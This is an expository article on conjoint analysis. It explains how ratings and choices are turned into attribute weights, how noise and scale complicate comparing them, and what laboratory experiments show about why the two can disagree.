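# Ratings versus choices as signals of what people value: the evidence from conjoint analysis

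## How ratings and choices are turned into attribute weights

Conjoint analysis is a family of survey methods for finding out how much people value each feature of something, such as a laptop, a credit card or a political candidate. People judge whole options that differ in several features, and an analyst estimates a weight for each feature from those judgments. Marketing researchers adopted the method around 1970, mainly to design and price products, and it has since spread to transport planning, environmental economics and political science. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, cite a figure of about 14,000 conjoint surveys a year.

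The judgments come in two main forms. People either score options one at a time (ratings-based conjoint) or see several together and pick one (choice-based conjoint). The two forms can give different weights for the same features, though they should agree, apart from some noise, if people held fixed values and simply reported them. When the weights differ, whoever uses the results (a firm setting a price, or lately an AI developer training a model on human feedback) has to decide which to believe.

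An attribute is a feature on which the options differ, such as price, and a level is one value it can take, such as $900. A profile is one option with a stated level on every attribute. A part-worth is the estimated contribution of one attribute level to the value of an option.

Green and Srinivasan (1990), in *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, define conjoint analysis as a "decompositional" method, meaning that it starts from overall evaluations and estimates the preferences behind them. Asking people directly what matters to them can give misleading answers. In one case Green and Srinivasan report, MBA students ranked salary sixth in importance when a researcher asked them, but the weights from their conjoint judgments put salary first. Students who would rather not admit to caring about money can still reveal it by preferring better-paid jobs.

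### From conjoint measurement to choice experiments

The name "conjoint analysis" comes from mathematical psychology. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a paper on "conjoint measurement". It set out axioms under which a person's ranking of combinations of two factors is enough to show that each factor contributes a measurable amount and that the amounts add up. For laptops, one condition is that a person who prefers the low price when the brand is well known must also prefer it when the brand is obscure. The theory did not allow for people who answer carelessly or change their minds.

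*Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) describes how conjoint analysis became a survey method. In 1965 Joseph Kruskal wrote a program that searched for the part-worths that best reproduce a rank order. Paul Green and his colleagues began experimenting with it in the late 1960s, and in 1971 Green and Vithala Rao published the first article on the method in a marketing journal. Users soon learned that people could rate the profiles on a numerical scale instead of ranking them, and that ordinary regression on the ratings was a robust alternative to the ranking programs. By the mid-1970s the conditions were in place for ratings and regression to spread quickly.

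Choice-based conjoint has different origins. In 1927, Louis Thurstone proposed that a person choosing between two things compares their values, each of which varies randomly. Daniel McFadden extended the idea in 1974 to choices among any number of options and gave economists a practical way to estimate it. In 1983, Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth combined this work with conjoint analysis. In their method, the researcher uses an experimental design to create sets of profiles, people pick one profile from each set, and a choice model converts the picks into part-worths. Some advocates of choice still argue that ratings lack a theory of choice. The textbook chapter *Preference Measurement* describes the choice-based form as the current default in commercial work.

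### Four ways to ask about a laptop

Suppose laptops differ on two attributes, brand (known or unknown) and price ($900 or $1,200). That makes four possible profiles, and a researcher can ask about them in at least four ways.

| Type of question | What the person sees | What the person answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single rating | One laptop: known brand, $1,200 | A score from 0 to 10 |
| Choice from a set | Two or more laptops side by side, sometimes with a "none of these" option | The one he or she would buy |
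| Graded pair comparison | Known brand at $1,200 beside unknown brand at $900 | A number from 1 (strongly prefer the left) to 9 (strongly prefer the right) |
| Self-explicated weights | No whole laptop, only the list of attributes and levels | A desirability score for each level, and 100 points divided between brand and price |

A choice from a set shows only which option a person prefers, while ratings and graded comparisons also show by how much, provided that people use the numbers evenly, so that the step from 3 to 4 means as much to them as the step from 8 to 9.

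The self-explicated method, the last row of the table, needs no statistics. As Green and Srinivasan describe it, the respondent usually rates the best level of each attribute 10 and the worst 0, then divides 100 points among the attributes. The analyst multiplies each rating by its attribute's points and adds the results. A respondent who gives price 55 points and brand 45 would value the cheap unknown laptop at 550 and the expensive known one at 450. The method works well with long lists of attributes. Its weakness is that "How important is price?" has no definite answer until the respondent knows which prices are on offer, and the respondent may well be thinking of prices in the shops rather than the two in the study. Green and Srinivasan therefore endorse a narrower definition, in which an attribute's importance is the value of moving from its worst level to its best.

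Some methods combine different types of questions. Adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA), a computer interview from Sawtooth Software, starts with a short self-explicated section, followed by graded pair comparisons, usually of profiles that show only two or three attributes. The program selects each new pair based on the earlier answers.

### Part-worths from ratings

Suppose a person rates the four laptops like this:

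| | Low price | High price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known brand | 9 | 6 |
| Unknown brand | 6 | 3 |

The analyst assumes that the value of a profile is the sum of the part-worths of its levels. This is the additive model. With the worst laptop as the starting point, it reads:

rating = a + b × (1 if the brand is known) + c × (1 if the price is low) + error

Here a = 3, b = 3 and c = 3 reproduce all four ratings exactly. Real ratings rarely fit exactly, so the analyst uses least squares, which picks the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared errors. If the person had given the best laptop a 10 instead of a 9, no additive model could match all four ratings. Least squares would put both effects at 3.5 and the starting point at 2.75, and would miss each rating by a quarter of a point. In a balanced design like this one, the estimated effect of an attribute is the average rating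 at one level minus the average at the other.

That quarter of a point might be a slip, or it might be a real interaction, if a low price pleases this person more when the brand is known. An additive model cannot represent interactions, and *Preference Measurement* warns that their effects end up in the part-worths and bias them. Analysts still usually leave interactions out. Green and Srinivasan cite evidence that models with interaction terms often predict worse than those without, because they have more terms to estimate from the same few answers.

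The number of answers a study collects limits how many weights it can estimate. Green and colleagues describe a study of credit cards with 12 attributes and 35 levels in total, which allow 186,624 different cards, far too many for anyone to rate. But an additive model has only 24 numbers to estimate (23 part-worths, since one level of each attribute serves as the zero point, and a constant), and an experimental design of 64 cards was enough to estimate each attribute's effect separately. Each respondent rated eight of the 64 cards and also answered direct questions. Green and Srinivasan report that the average commercial study of the 1980s used only 16 profiles for eight attributes with three levels each. The additive model for such a study has 17 unknowns, one more than the number of ratings.

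The analyst can calculate an attribute's importance by dividing the range of its part-worths by the sum of the ranges of all attributes. For the laptops, brand and price each have a range of 3 points, so each has an importance of 50%.

This percentage depends on the study's design as well as on what the person values. If the high price had been $2,000, the price range would have been wider and the importance of price greater, even though the person's values were the same. The number of levels also affects importance. In one experiment that Green and Srinivasan describe, researchers added two intermediate prices to the existing three without changing the highest or lowest, and the importance of price rose by seven percentage points. Importances from a ratings study and a choice study are therefore comparable only if both used the same attributes and levels.

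### Part-worths from choices

Now suppose the researcher asks for choices instead. When 100 people choose between two laptops of the same brand at different prices, 88 take the cheaper one. When 100 people choose between the cheap laptop from the unknown brand and the expensive one from the known brand, 60 take the cheap one.

Regression on scores will not do here, since there are no scores. The analyst needs a model of how values produce choices, and the standard one is the random-utility model. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999), in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory*, write the value (the "utility") of option i as

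U(i) = V(i) + ε(i)

V is the part that the attributes explain, and it has the same additive form as before. ε covers everything else, such as attributes the researcher left out, moods, misreadings, and differences between people that the model does not capture. The person takes the option with the highest U. Because the researcher cannot observe ε, he or she can predict only the probability of each choice. Hensher and colleagues point out that this would be true even if every consumer were deterministic, since the randomness lies in what the researcher cannot see.

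What the probabilities look like depends on the distribution of ε. If the errors are independent of one another and all follow a bell-like curve known as the type I extreme value distribution, the result is the logit formula:

probability of choosing i = exp(V(i)) / sum of exp(V) over all options in the set

With only two options, this simplifies to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the first option over the second equals the first option's V minus the second's.

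When the two laptops have the same brand, they differ only in price, and the odds are 88 to 12 in favor of the cheaper one. The price effect is therefore ln(88/12) = 1.99. In the other question, the cheaper laptop has the less preferred brand, and the odds in its favor are 60 to 40. The price effect minus the brand effect is therefore ln(60/40) = 0.41, so the brand effect is 1.59 (calculated from unrounded values). The importance of price is 1.99 / (1.99 + 1.59), or 56%.

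A real survey has dozens of different sets, and this shortcut doesn't work. Instead, a computer searches for the part-worths that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For these two questions, it would give the same 1.99 and 1.59.

The example assumes that all 100 people have the same values and that their choices differ only by chance, which is false of most groups. One could fit a separate model to each person, as ratings studies commonly do, but a dozen choices provide too little information. If someone takes the cheaper laptop every time, maximum likelihood can't give a finite estimate of the price effect, because a larger effect always fits those choices better.

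Hierarchical Bayes estimation avoids this problem by estimating everyone's part-worths together. In the lower of its two layers, each person's choices follow the logit formula with that person's own part-worths. In the upper layer, those part-worths are draws from a population distribution, usually normal, whose average and spread the method also estimates. Each individual's estimate is a compromise between that person's own answers and what is usual in the population, and the population counts for less when the person's choices reveal more. The shopper who always takes the cheaper laptop ends up with a large but finite price effect. *Preference Measurement* calls this the method behind commercial choice-based conjoint, since it makes individual estimates possible from a handful of choices.

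### Why the raw numbers cannot be compared

The ratings gave a price effect of 3 and the choices a price effect of 1.99. These numbers have different units, so the smaller one does not show that price matters less in choices. The 3 is in points on the rating scale, and the 1.99 is in multiples of the size of the random part ε.

A second group of shoppers might make exactly the same trade-offs as the first but be half as attentive, so that the random part of their choices is twice as large. Their choices would be closer to an even split. About 73 of 100 would take the lower price when the brand is the same, and about 55 would take the cheaper laptop from an unknown brand over the more expensive one from a known brand. The logit estimates would be 0.99 for price and 0.79 for brand. Both effects are half as large as in the first group, even though the two groups have the same values, and the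 importance of price is still 56%.

Scale is the size of the part-worths relative to the randomness of the choices. In the logit model, it is an unobserved multiplier on every part-worth. Hensher and colleagues explain that analysts cannot separate scale from the part-worths using one set of choices, because large part-worths with a lot of noise predict the same behaviour as small part-worths with little noise. The software therefore fixes the variance of the noise at an arbitrary value, about 1.64 in the logit. *Preference Measurement* notes a similar problem between individuals. If two respondents have identical relative preferences but one is consistent and the other erratic, their part-worths will differ proportionally, and an analyst can easily mistake this for a difference in taste.

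Ratios of weights can be compared between ratings and choices because the hidden multiplier cancels. Attribute importance and the money value of a feature are both such ratios. In the ratings, the known brand is worth as much as the whole price difference, $300. In the choices, it is worth 1.59/1.99 of that difference, or about $240, if value falls linearly with price.

Scale causes a second difficulty when an analyst wants to predict choices from ratings. The analyst needs a rule to turn the part-worths into probabilities, and the obvious candidate is the logit formula. With a price effect of 3, it predicts that 95% of people will take the cheaper of two laptops of the same brand. If the questionnaire had used a scale from 0 to 100 and the person had answered 90, 60, 60 and 30, the price effect would be 30 and the predicted share almost 100%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted share would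 be 57%. Green and Srinivasan point out that applying such rules to conjoint part-worths usually involves arbitrary assumptions about scaling. Orme (2015), in *Including Holdout Choice Tasks in Conjoint Studies*, recommends adjusting the scale until the predictions match some actual choices. The analyst lowers the scale if the model exaggerates the share of the most popular option and raises it if the predicted shares are too even.

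### Telling noise from values

Part-worths from two kinds of question can differ either because people answered one kind more erratically or because the weights themselves are different. Hensher and colleagues give a way to distinguish the two. If only the noise differs, every part-worth in one set should be the same multiple of its counterpart in the other, so a plot of one set against the other should be a straight line through the origin, with a slope equal to the ratio of the two scales. If the weights differ, the points will not all fall on one such line.

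In the laptop example, the ratings give part-worths of 3 for brand and 3 for price, and the choices give 1.59 and 1.99. When the ratings estimates are plotted against the choice estimates, the points do not lie on one line through the origin. But estimates from 100 people are uncertain, so a formal test is needed. The analyst fits the two data sets separately, then fits them again with the part-worths restricted to be proportional, and compares how probable the data are under each fit. Twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, where K is the number of part-worths the two data sets share.

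Here K is 2. If brand and price had equal weights, choices would split evenly between the cheap laptop from an unknown brand and the expensive one from a known brand, but the observed split was 60 to 40. Assuming that the rating weights are exact and the answers independent, the test statistic is 4.03, just above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the analyst would treat the difference as one of values. With 50 people per question and the same percentages, the statistic would be 2.01, and the analyst would attribute the whole difference to noise.

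A fair comparison also requires a model that suits both kinds of answer, but regression treats ratings as evenly spaced numbers. Hensher and colleagues show how to avoid that assumption by converting ratings into choices. The laptop that scored 9 counts as the choice from all four. The two that scored 6 tie, so the analyst creates two more choice sets, each pairing one of them with the laptop that scored 3, and counts the higher-rated laptop as the choice. The analyst can then pool these implied choices over many respondents and fit the choice model to them as usual. Hensher and colleagues would discard any conclusions that change when the spacing is removed, because those conclusions depended on it.

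Their own reading of the evidence is that noise explains most of the differences. They count more than a dozen tests of proportionality on different sources of data, with few serious rejections, and argue that the burden of proof now lies with psychologists who think otherwise. One of the cases is close to the present subject. Morikawa (1994) compared real choices between rail and car for intercity travel in the Netherlands with graded pair comparisons of the same alternatives, and found the two sets of part-worths proportional. The ratio of the scales was 0.27, which means that the random part of the survey answers had a standard deviation nearly four times that of the real choices. (Hensher and colleagues write "variance", but scale is the inverse of the standard deviation. The variance would be about 14 times as large.)

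I would not call this decisive because, as the laptop example shows, a small study can fail to reject proportionality even when the weights differ. Many of the studies that Hensher and colleagues cite also compare surveys with market behaviour rather than ratings with choices. Still, they reasonably ask anyone who claims that ratings and choices reveal different values to show first that a difference in noise does not explain the result. Even when proportionality is rejected, the reason may be that people used a different decision rule while their values stayed the same.

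### Testing the predictions

When two methods give different weights, researchers usually choose between them by comparing how well they predict. Most studies use holdout tasks, which are choices that respondents make in the same survey but that the analyst leaves out of the estimation. The analyst then checks how well the part-worths estimated from the remaining questions predict those choices.

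Orme advises against holdout tasks in which everybody agrees on the best option, because any model will predict them correctly, and against tasks in which all options are equally attractive, because a random guess will match the shares. For three options, Orme suggests aiming for a split of about 50, 30 and 20%. Two tasks are enough to expose a gross error in the data or the analysis. According to work by Keith Chrzan that Orme cites, telling which of two models is better takes about five tasks if the models differ a good deal, and perhaps 15 or more if they differ little.

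Researchers commonly measure a model's success in two ways. The hit rate is the share of individual choices the model predicts correctly when it assumes each person will choose the option with the highest estimated value for them. Random guessing gives a hit rate of 50% with two options and 25% with four. The share-prediction error measures accuracy for the group. It is the average absolute gap, in percentage points, between the share of people the model predicts will choose each option and the share who chose it. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* (Huber and colleagues, 1993) used both and presented the second as a new measure.

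A model can have a good hit rate and still predict market shares badly, or the reverse. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose laptop A and 40 choose laptop B. A model that predicts A for everybody has a hit rate of 60% but overestimates A's share by 40 percentage points. A second model predicts the shares exactly but gets 20 of the A choosers and 20 of the B choosers wrong, so its hit rate is also 60%. A manufacturer deciding how many laptops to build would want the second model, but the two are equally poor at showing what a particular person values.

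Multiplying all of a person's part-worths by ten does not change which option ranks first, so the hit rate stays the same, but it can greatly change the shares from the logit formula. A ratings-based model can therefore have a good hit rate but a large share error just because nobody adjusted its scale. A third measure, the mean hit probability, is the average probability that the model gave to the options people actually chose, and it also depends on scale. *validateHOT* (Schramm and Lichters, 2025), a software package for analysing holdout tasks, includes it alongside the hit rate.

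### The ceiling on hit rates

Part of what people answer in surveys is close to random, and no model can predict that part. A hit rate of 80% might therefore be mediocre or close to the best possible, depending on how consistent the answers are. Researchers can measure that consistency by asking the same people the same question twice.

Suppose that each person has a true preference between two options and reports it with probability π, and that slips on the two occasions are independent. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong. So the rate of agreement is

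p = π² + (1 − π)²

A model that always predicted people's true preferences would match their reported answers a share π of the time, so π is the highest possible hit rate. It can be calculated from p, the share of people who repeat their answer when asked again: π = (1 + √(2p − 1)) / 2. If 90% of people repeat their answer, π = 0.947, and a model with a hit rate of 85% reaches about nine tenths of the maximum.

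Clayton and colleagues use the same relation, written in terms of the chance of a slip, and find that real surveys fall short of 90%. They re-ran eight published conjoint studies from political science with new respondents. Each person made five choices between two profiles, then a sixth that repeated the first pair with left and right swapped. On average, 77% chose the same profile again, ranging from 73.0 to 80.7% across the studies. The formula turns those figures into ceilings of 84 to 89%. Inattention seems to explain little of the inconsistency, because the figures already exclude people who failed an attention check. Memory should not have inflated the figures much, since none of the 9,472 respondents across all the project's surveys reported noticing the repeated question.

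Repeated questions also show how firm people's preferences are. In the laptop example, a 60 to 40 split could mean that 60 people firmly want the cheap laptop and 40 firmly want the known brand, or that all 100 waver and choose the cheap one 60% of the time. When the question is repeated, everyone gives the same answer in the first case, but only 52% do in the second (0.6² + 0.4²).

The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that every person has the same chance of a slip on every question. If some people are steadier than others, it puts the ceiling somewhat too high. For example, if half of the respondents never slip and the other half slip one time in five, the true ceiling is 90%, but the formula gives 91%. The formula also holds only for choices between two options. Orme suggests that a model with a hit rate of 50% is doing about as well as it can if people repeat only 50% of their answers.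 That is right for pairs, but in a set of four, slips can fall on any of three wrong options, so two wrong answers seldom match. The same 50% agreement would then allow a hit rate of up to about 68% if the slips were spread evenly.

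## Laboratory experiments on why ratings and choices disagree

When a conjoint survey produces different weights from ratings and choices, it can be hard to tell why, because the two questionnaires usually differ in several ways at once. Psychologists have looked for the reason in smaller experiments that keep the options the same and change only the question. Most of these experiments use two options and two attributes.

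Even then, two things can change. One is the response: a person may give a score, name a price or pick an option. The other is the presentation: he or she may see one option alone (separate evaluation) or several side by side (joint evaluation). Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, point out that researchers and everyday life often mix the two up. Anyone who chooses must have at least two options in view, whereas scores and prices often come one option at a time. An ordinary comparison of ratings-based and choice-based conjoint therefore changes both. The experiments in this section fall into four groups:

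| | Same presentation | Different presentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same response** | Asking the same question twice, which measures noise | Naming prices for programmers or CD players, seen alone or together |
| **Different response** | Choosing between engineers or matching them; choosing or rating microwave ovens seen together | Choosing between two settlements, or rating each one alone |

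### The most important attribute weighs more in choice

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic varied how people responded while showing them both options. In one problem, a company needs a production engineer. Candidate A scores 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, and candidate B scores 78 and 91. Most people asked to choose between them picked A.

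Other participants did a matching task. They saw the same candidates with one score missing, and filled in the number that would make the two equally good. If someone wrote 83 for A's missing human relations score, they thought A needed 83 to equal B, so the real A, with 76, must be worse in their view. Typical matching answers implied a preference for B.

The answers also imply how people trade one attribute against the other. A is 8 points ahead on technical knowledge and B is 15 points ahead on human relations, so a person who chooses A values a technical point at more than 15/8, or about 1.9, human relations points. Someone who writes 83 leaves B only 8 points ahead and so values the two kinds of points equally. Technical knowledge, presumably the more important attribute in a production engineer, counted for more among the people who chose than among those who wrote in a score, which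 is called the prominence effect. Both groups compared the two candidates directly, so differences in presentation cannot explain it.

*Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* argues that choosing favours the main attribute because of the purpose of the task. People who choose have to tell the options apart, while people who match have to make them equal, and the main attribute gets more weight when the aim is to tell options apart. This explanation can be tested because a task's purpose can differ from the type of response people give. In choice-based matching, for example, people make a series of choices, but the aim is to find the point where they are indifferent between the options. Three studies extended the effect to this and other tasks, and their results supported the goal explanation over its competitors.

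Matching is rare in conjoint surveys, but the effect also appears when choices are compared with ratings. In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues had people choose between apartments and rate their attractiveness. The attribute that people judged more important affected their choices more than their ratings. Graded pair comparisons may behave more like choices than like single ratings. Hsee and colleagues cite work by Gregory Fischer and Scott Hawkins in which the main attribute had more weight in choices and in judgments of strength of preference than in matching or pricing.

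### Price is easy to compare and brand is not

In the best-known reversal, from 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a bet with a high chance of a small prize and another with a low chance of a larger one. People often chose the safer bet but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one. The usual explanation is that stating a price in dollars makes people focus on the dollars in the bet. This is called the compatibility effect: an attribute gets extra weight when it suits the way the question is asked.

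Nowlis and Simonson (1997), in *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, applied the idea to shopping. They call price a "comparable" attribute because people can easily see that one oven costs $40 less than another. Brand name is an "enriched" attribute because it is informative on its own, but the difference between Goldstar and Panasonic can't be calculated like a difference in price. They predicted that comparable attributes would weigh more when people compare products directly, and enriched attributes would weigh more when people judge each product by itself.

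In one of their experiments, which Hsee and colleagues describe, the products included a $139 Goldstar microwave oven and a $179 Panasonic. People who chose preferred the Goldstar, and people who rated how likely they were to buy each product preferred the Panasonic. Both groups saw all the products together, so the response alone was enough to reverse the preference. Ignorance of prices does not seem to be the reason either, because the reversal was just as large when participants knew that microwaves cost between $99 and $299. (Hsee and colleagues add that this may be a weak test. Most people already know roughly what a microwave costs, and a range of $200 can make a difference of $40 look small.)

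For shoppers who care most about price, the prominence effect would also favour the Goldstar in choice. The two explanations make opposite predictions when brand matters most, because prominence would then give brand more weight in choice and compatibility would give it less. Nowlis and Simonson examined rival explanations and found the same pattern with other attributes of the two types, which supports their account. Conjoint surveys that include both brand and price offer a further test.

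Compatibility also fits what researchers know about how people choose. In a 2026 preprint, Mezzadri and Woodford cite many studies in which people seem to compare options one attribute at a time and then combine the results. The random-utility model behind choice-based conjoint instead describes a person who values each option as a whole and picks the one with the highest value. The model may still predict choices well, but an attribute that is awkward to compare could lose influence when people compare options one attribute at a time.

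Reversals can also occur when people change how they combine the attributes rather than how they weight them. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that their data on bets contradicted the theory of Tversky and colleagues, in which the task changes the weights, and that a change in the combination rule fitted better. Under certain conditions, people seemed to add probability and prize when they rated a bet's attractiveness but to multiply them when they priced it. If $100 counts as one unit of value, adding gives 1.20 for a 90% chance of $30 and 1.15 for a 35% chance of $80, so the safer bet gets the higher rating. Multiplying gives 0.27 and 0.28, so the riskier bet gets the higher price. The person's view of the odds and the money is the same in both tasks, but an analyst who fitted an additive model to both sets of answers would probably report a change in weights.

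### Some attributes mean little until there is something to compare

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the response fixed and changed the presentation, the opposite of what Tversky and colleagues did. Hsee asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs in the past two years. The other had a 3.0 average and had written 70. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, but all of them stated the salary they would pay.

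Students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, an average of $33,200 against $31,200 for the one with better grades. Among students who saw only one candidate, the average offer was $26,800 for the experienced one and $32,700 for the one with better grades. The $2,000 gap among students who saw both could well be chance (p = 0.1), but the change in the gap between the two groups is far too large for that.

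Hsee's explanation is that the students knew what a 4.9 average meant but had no idea whether 70 KY programs was a lot. When asked how well they understood each number, on a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs. An attribute that is hard to judge in isolation has little influence until people can compare it with that of a second option.

If that is right, telling people what the numbers mean should remove the reversal. Hsee tried this on 202 students with two CD players, one that held more discs and one with better sound. The measure of sound quality was "total harmonic distortion", and everybody learned that less is better. Half also learned that players on the market range from 0.002% (best) to 0.012% (worst). These are the average prices the students would pay:

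| What they knew about distortion | Presentation | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Less is better | Alone | $212 | $256 |
| Less is better, and the market range | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Less is better, and the market range | Alone | $222 | $177 |

One sentence about the market reversed the order of the two players among people who saw only one of them. Prominence explains this poorly, because the sentence gives listeners no reason to care more about sound quality.

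Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score. Among students who knew nothing else about the exam, the average rating was 5.13 for a score of 1,100 and 5.84 for a score of 1,400, a difference of 0.71 points. The difference was 2.28 points among students who knew that the average score was 1,250, and 5.26 points among those who knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400. In conjoint analysis, each difference would be the range of the exam's part-worths. If a second attribute had a range of 3 points in all three groups, the exam's importance would rise from 19% to 64%, even though no student had changed their mind about what makes a good applicant.

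Separate evaluation can even favour an option that is worse in every way that should matter. In another of Hsee's experiments, one set of dinnerware had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets would pay more for the larger one. Among people who saw only one set, those shown the smaller set would pay more. Without a comparison, it is easy to tell that broken pieces are bad but hard to judge whether 31 intact pieces is a lot.

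In 1992, Max Bazerman and colleagues studied how people judged settlements of a dispute between neighbours. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people saw both, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. Hsee and colleagues think this is because $600 is hard to judge alone, while unfairness is obvious. Bazerman and two other colleagues later suggested that people want equal treatment but feel they should take the larger sum, and that comparing the settlements strengthens this feeling. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and it changed how people responded as well as whether they saw the settlements together. If Bazerman's reading is correct, the comparison suppressed a concern for fairness that the separate ratings reflect,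 so joint evaluation isn't simply better informed.

Outside the laboratory, too, people sometimes favor one product when they judge each singly and a different one when they choose among competitors. *When Judgments and Preferences Fail to Conform* reports these reversals among experienced shoppers who made binding purchases of real products.

In a ratings-based conjoint survey, though, the presentation is only partly separate. Respondents may see one profile at a time, but by the tenth laptop they have a good idea of the prices on offer. Hsee and colleagues make the same point about anyone who evaluates several options in sequence. The problem should be worst for the first few profiles and for surveys that ask each person to rate just one. Researchers can reduce it by showing the full range of every attribute at the start.

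### The apartment that moved from 28th to 80th

Knowing the range also affects how large a difference looks. An extra $50 of rent seems larger when rents vary by $100 than when they vary by $500. *The Role of Task and Context in Preference Measurement* (1996) varied both the range and the type of response, giving four conditions. Participants either chose between or rated apartments described by monthly rent and distance to campus. They saw either a narrow range of rents with a wide range of distances or the reverse.

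All four included the same 25 apartments. One of these was the most expensive and the closest to campus, and its place in the order of preference varied from the 28th percentile to the 80th, or roughly from 7th to 20th out of 25. The range and the response both contributed, and changing either one alone could reverse the order of a given pair of apartments. The paper's interpretation is that the range alters how good or bad each rent and distance seems, while the response alters the weights given to rent and distance. Mellers, Weber and colleagues likewise found that they could explain reversals between choices and ratings of apartments using the same underlying values for both tasks, as long as the weights or the strategy could differ.

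The effect of range complicates the advice to compare importances only between studies with the same levels. A wider range of rents should raise the importance of rent, but if it also makes each dollar seem smaller, the importance will rise less than it should. If the perceived size of a dollar fell in inverse proportion to the range, the importance would not rise at all.

### Can the disagreement arise without any change in weights?

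The explanations so far all assume that people's evaluations depend in some way on the question. *Task Sensitivity and Noise* (Evangelidis, 2023) proposes a more mechanical explanation, that choices detect smaller differences in value than ratings do and that ratings sometimes contain more random error. In simulations and experiments, the option with the higher value therefore won a larger majority in choices than in ratings.

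Ratings and choices disagree partly because rating scales are coarse. Suppose 80 of 100 shoppers value laptop A at 0.3 points more than laptop B on a scale from 0 to 10, and the other 20 value B at 0.3 points more. If they choose without mistakes, A gets 80% of the choices. If they instead rate both laptops in whole numbers, a shopper who values them at 6.6 and 6.3 answers 7 and 6, but one who values them at 6.9 and 6.6 answers 7 to both. If values are spread evenly between the whole numbers, only 30% of shoppers give the laptops different scores, so 24 rate A higher, 6 rate B higher and 70 give a tie.

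What the researcher reports then depends on what he or she does with the ties:

| Treatment of ties | Share preferring A |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as no preference for A | 24% |
| Split them equally between A and B | 59% |
| Leave them out | 80% |

Leaving out ties does not remove random error, however. Suppose everybody values A half a point more than B. If the error in a choice has a standard deviation of half a point and the error in each rating has one of a full point, 84% of people will choose A but only 64% will rate it higher, even on a scale fine enough to prevent ties. (This assumes bell-shaped errors that are independent of one another.)

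In these examples A keeps its lead, except where ties count against it. But ratings can favour the option that fewer people choose if those people have stronger preferences. Suppose 60 people prefer A by 0.3 points and 40 prefer B by 2 points. A gets 60% of the choices. In whole-number ratings, 18 people score A higher, 40 score B higher and 42 score them equally, so A's share without the ties is 31%. The average rating also favours B. No one has changed a weight. Both results are correct, because most people prefer A but B has the higher average value. Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau (2025) found that people easily confuse the two. They take a 90% majority for A to mean that people like A much better on average, when a slight average preference is more likely.

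Evangelidis's account could explain many cases in which choices and ratings favour the same option by different margins. It explains the microwave oven result less well. Noise and ties could make choices and ratings favour different ovens only if the people who preferred the Panasonic felt more strongly than those who preferred the Goldstar, and a similar imbalance would have to occur in other products whenever a better price competed with a better brand. The account has the same problem with the engineer result, which a coarse scale can't explain because people filled in the matching numbers themselves.

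The account cannot explain the reversals between joint and separate evaluation in Hsee's experiments. Both groups of students named prices, and the results are averages. Rounding and random error make averages less precise, but they do not shift them systematically unless answers pile up at one end of the scale. They cannot explain why students valued the experienced programmer at $6,400 less when they judged that candidate alone, or why information about distortion changed which of two CD players they valued more. Evangelidis does list joint or separate presentation among the things that affect the gap between choice and ratings, along with the fineness of the scale, the kind of judgment required and the size of the difference in value.

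By the same reasoning, the account should concern researchers who compare majorities more than those who compare weights, as in conjoint analysis. Regression estimates part-worths from average differences between ratings, so ties matter little over many profiles, and extra noise widens the margin of error without favouring price over brand. In a choice model, extra noise changes only the scale of the part-worths. If ratings and choices differed only in sensitivity and noise, the two sets of part-worths should therefore pass the test of proportionality.

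The gain in sensitivity from comparing instead of rating will also vary with the material. In *Rating or comparing?*, observers judged videos of expected and unexpected events, either by rating them or by comparing pairs. The methods were about equally reliable, and comparison separated the two kinds of event only modestly better. The task tested perception, not preference, but the result suggests that choice does not always have a large advantage over rating.

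The older research on bets also considers noise. Collins and James (2015) conclude that a pricing procedure can produce fewer reversals just by matching binary choice more closely, without people's behaviour being fundamentally more rational. Two methods can therefore agree because they share a bias, which is one reason to run experiments where the correct values are known, such as the ski-trip experiments.

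### Choices depend more on circumstances than prices do

The recent paper *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences ...* reports 22 studies of which kind of answer changes more when the circumstances change. In one, 400 Americans considered two macarons delivered early or three delivered a week later. The early delivery was immediate for some participants and 51 weeks away for others. Half the participants chose between the two options, and half stated what they would pay for each.

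Among those who chose, 43% preferred three macarons when the early delivery was immediate, compared with 88% when both deliveries were about a year away. Among those who named prices, the share rose less, from 76% to 88%. The paper's explanation is that a question about money makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere, which keeps their answers more stable. As this theory predicts, the difference between the methods depended on whether the options had attributes that correlate with market prices, such as quantity.

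Ties could have distorted the comparison. The researchers left out 59 people who named the same price for both options, about three in ten of those who named prices, while those who chose could not express indifference. A second experiment, with 200 British participants and home-cleaning services, let choosers say they were indifferent. Only 14 people in the whole experiment were indifferent, and the share who chose the larger but later package still rose from 35% to 81% when both dates were further off. Nearly everyone who named prices offered more for the larger package whatever the dates, so ties do not explain the disagreement. But that share was already so close to 100% that it had little room to rise, which may make the prices look steadier than they are.

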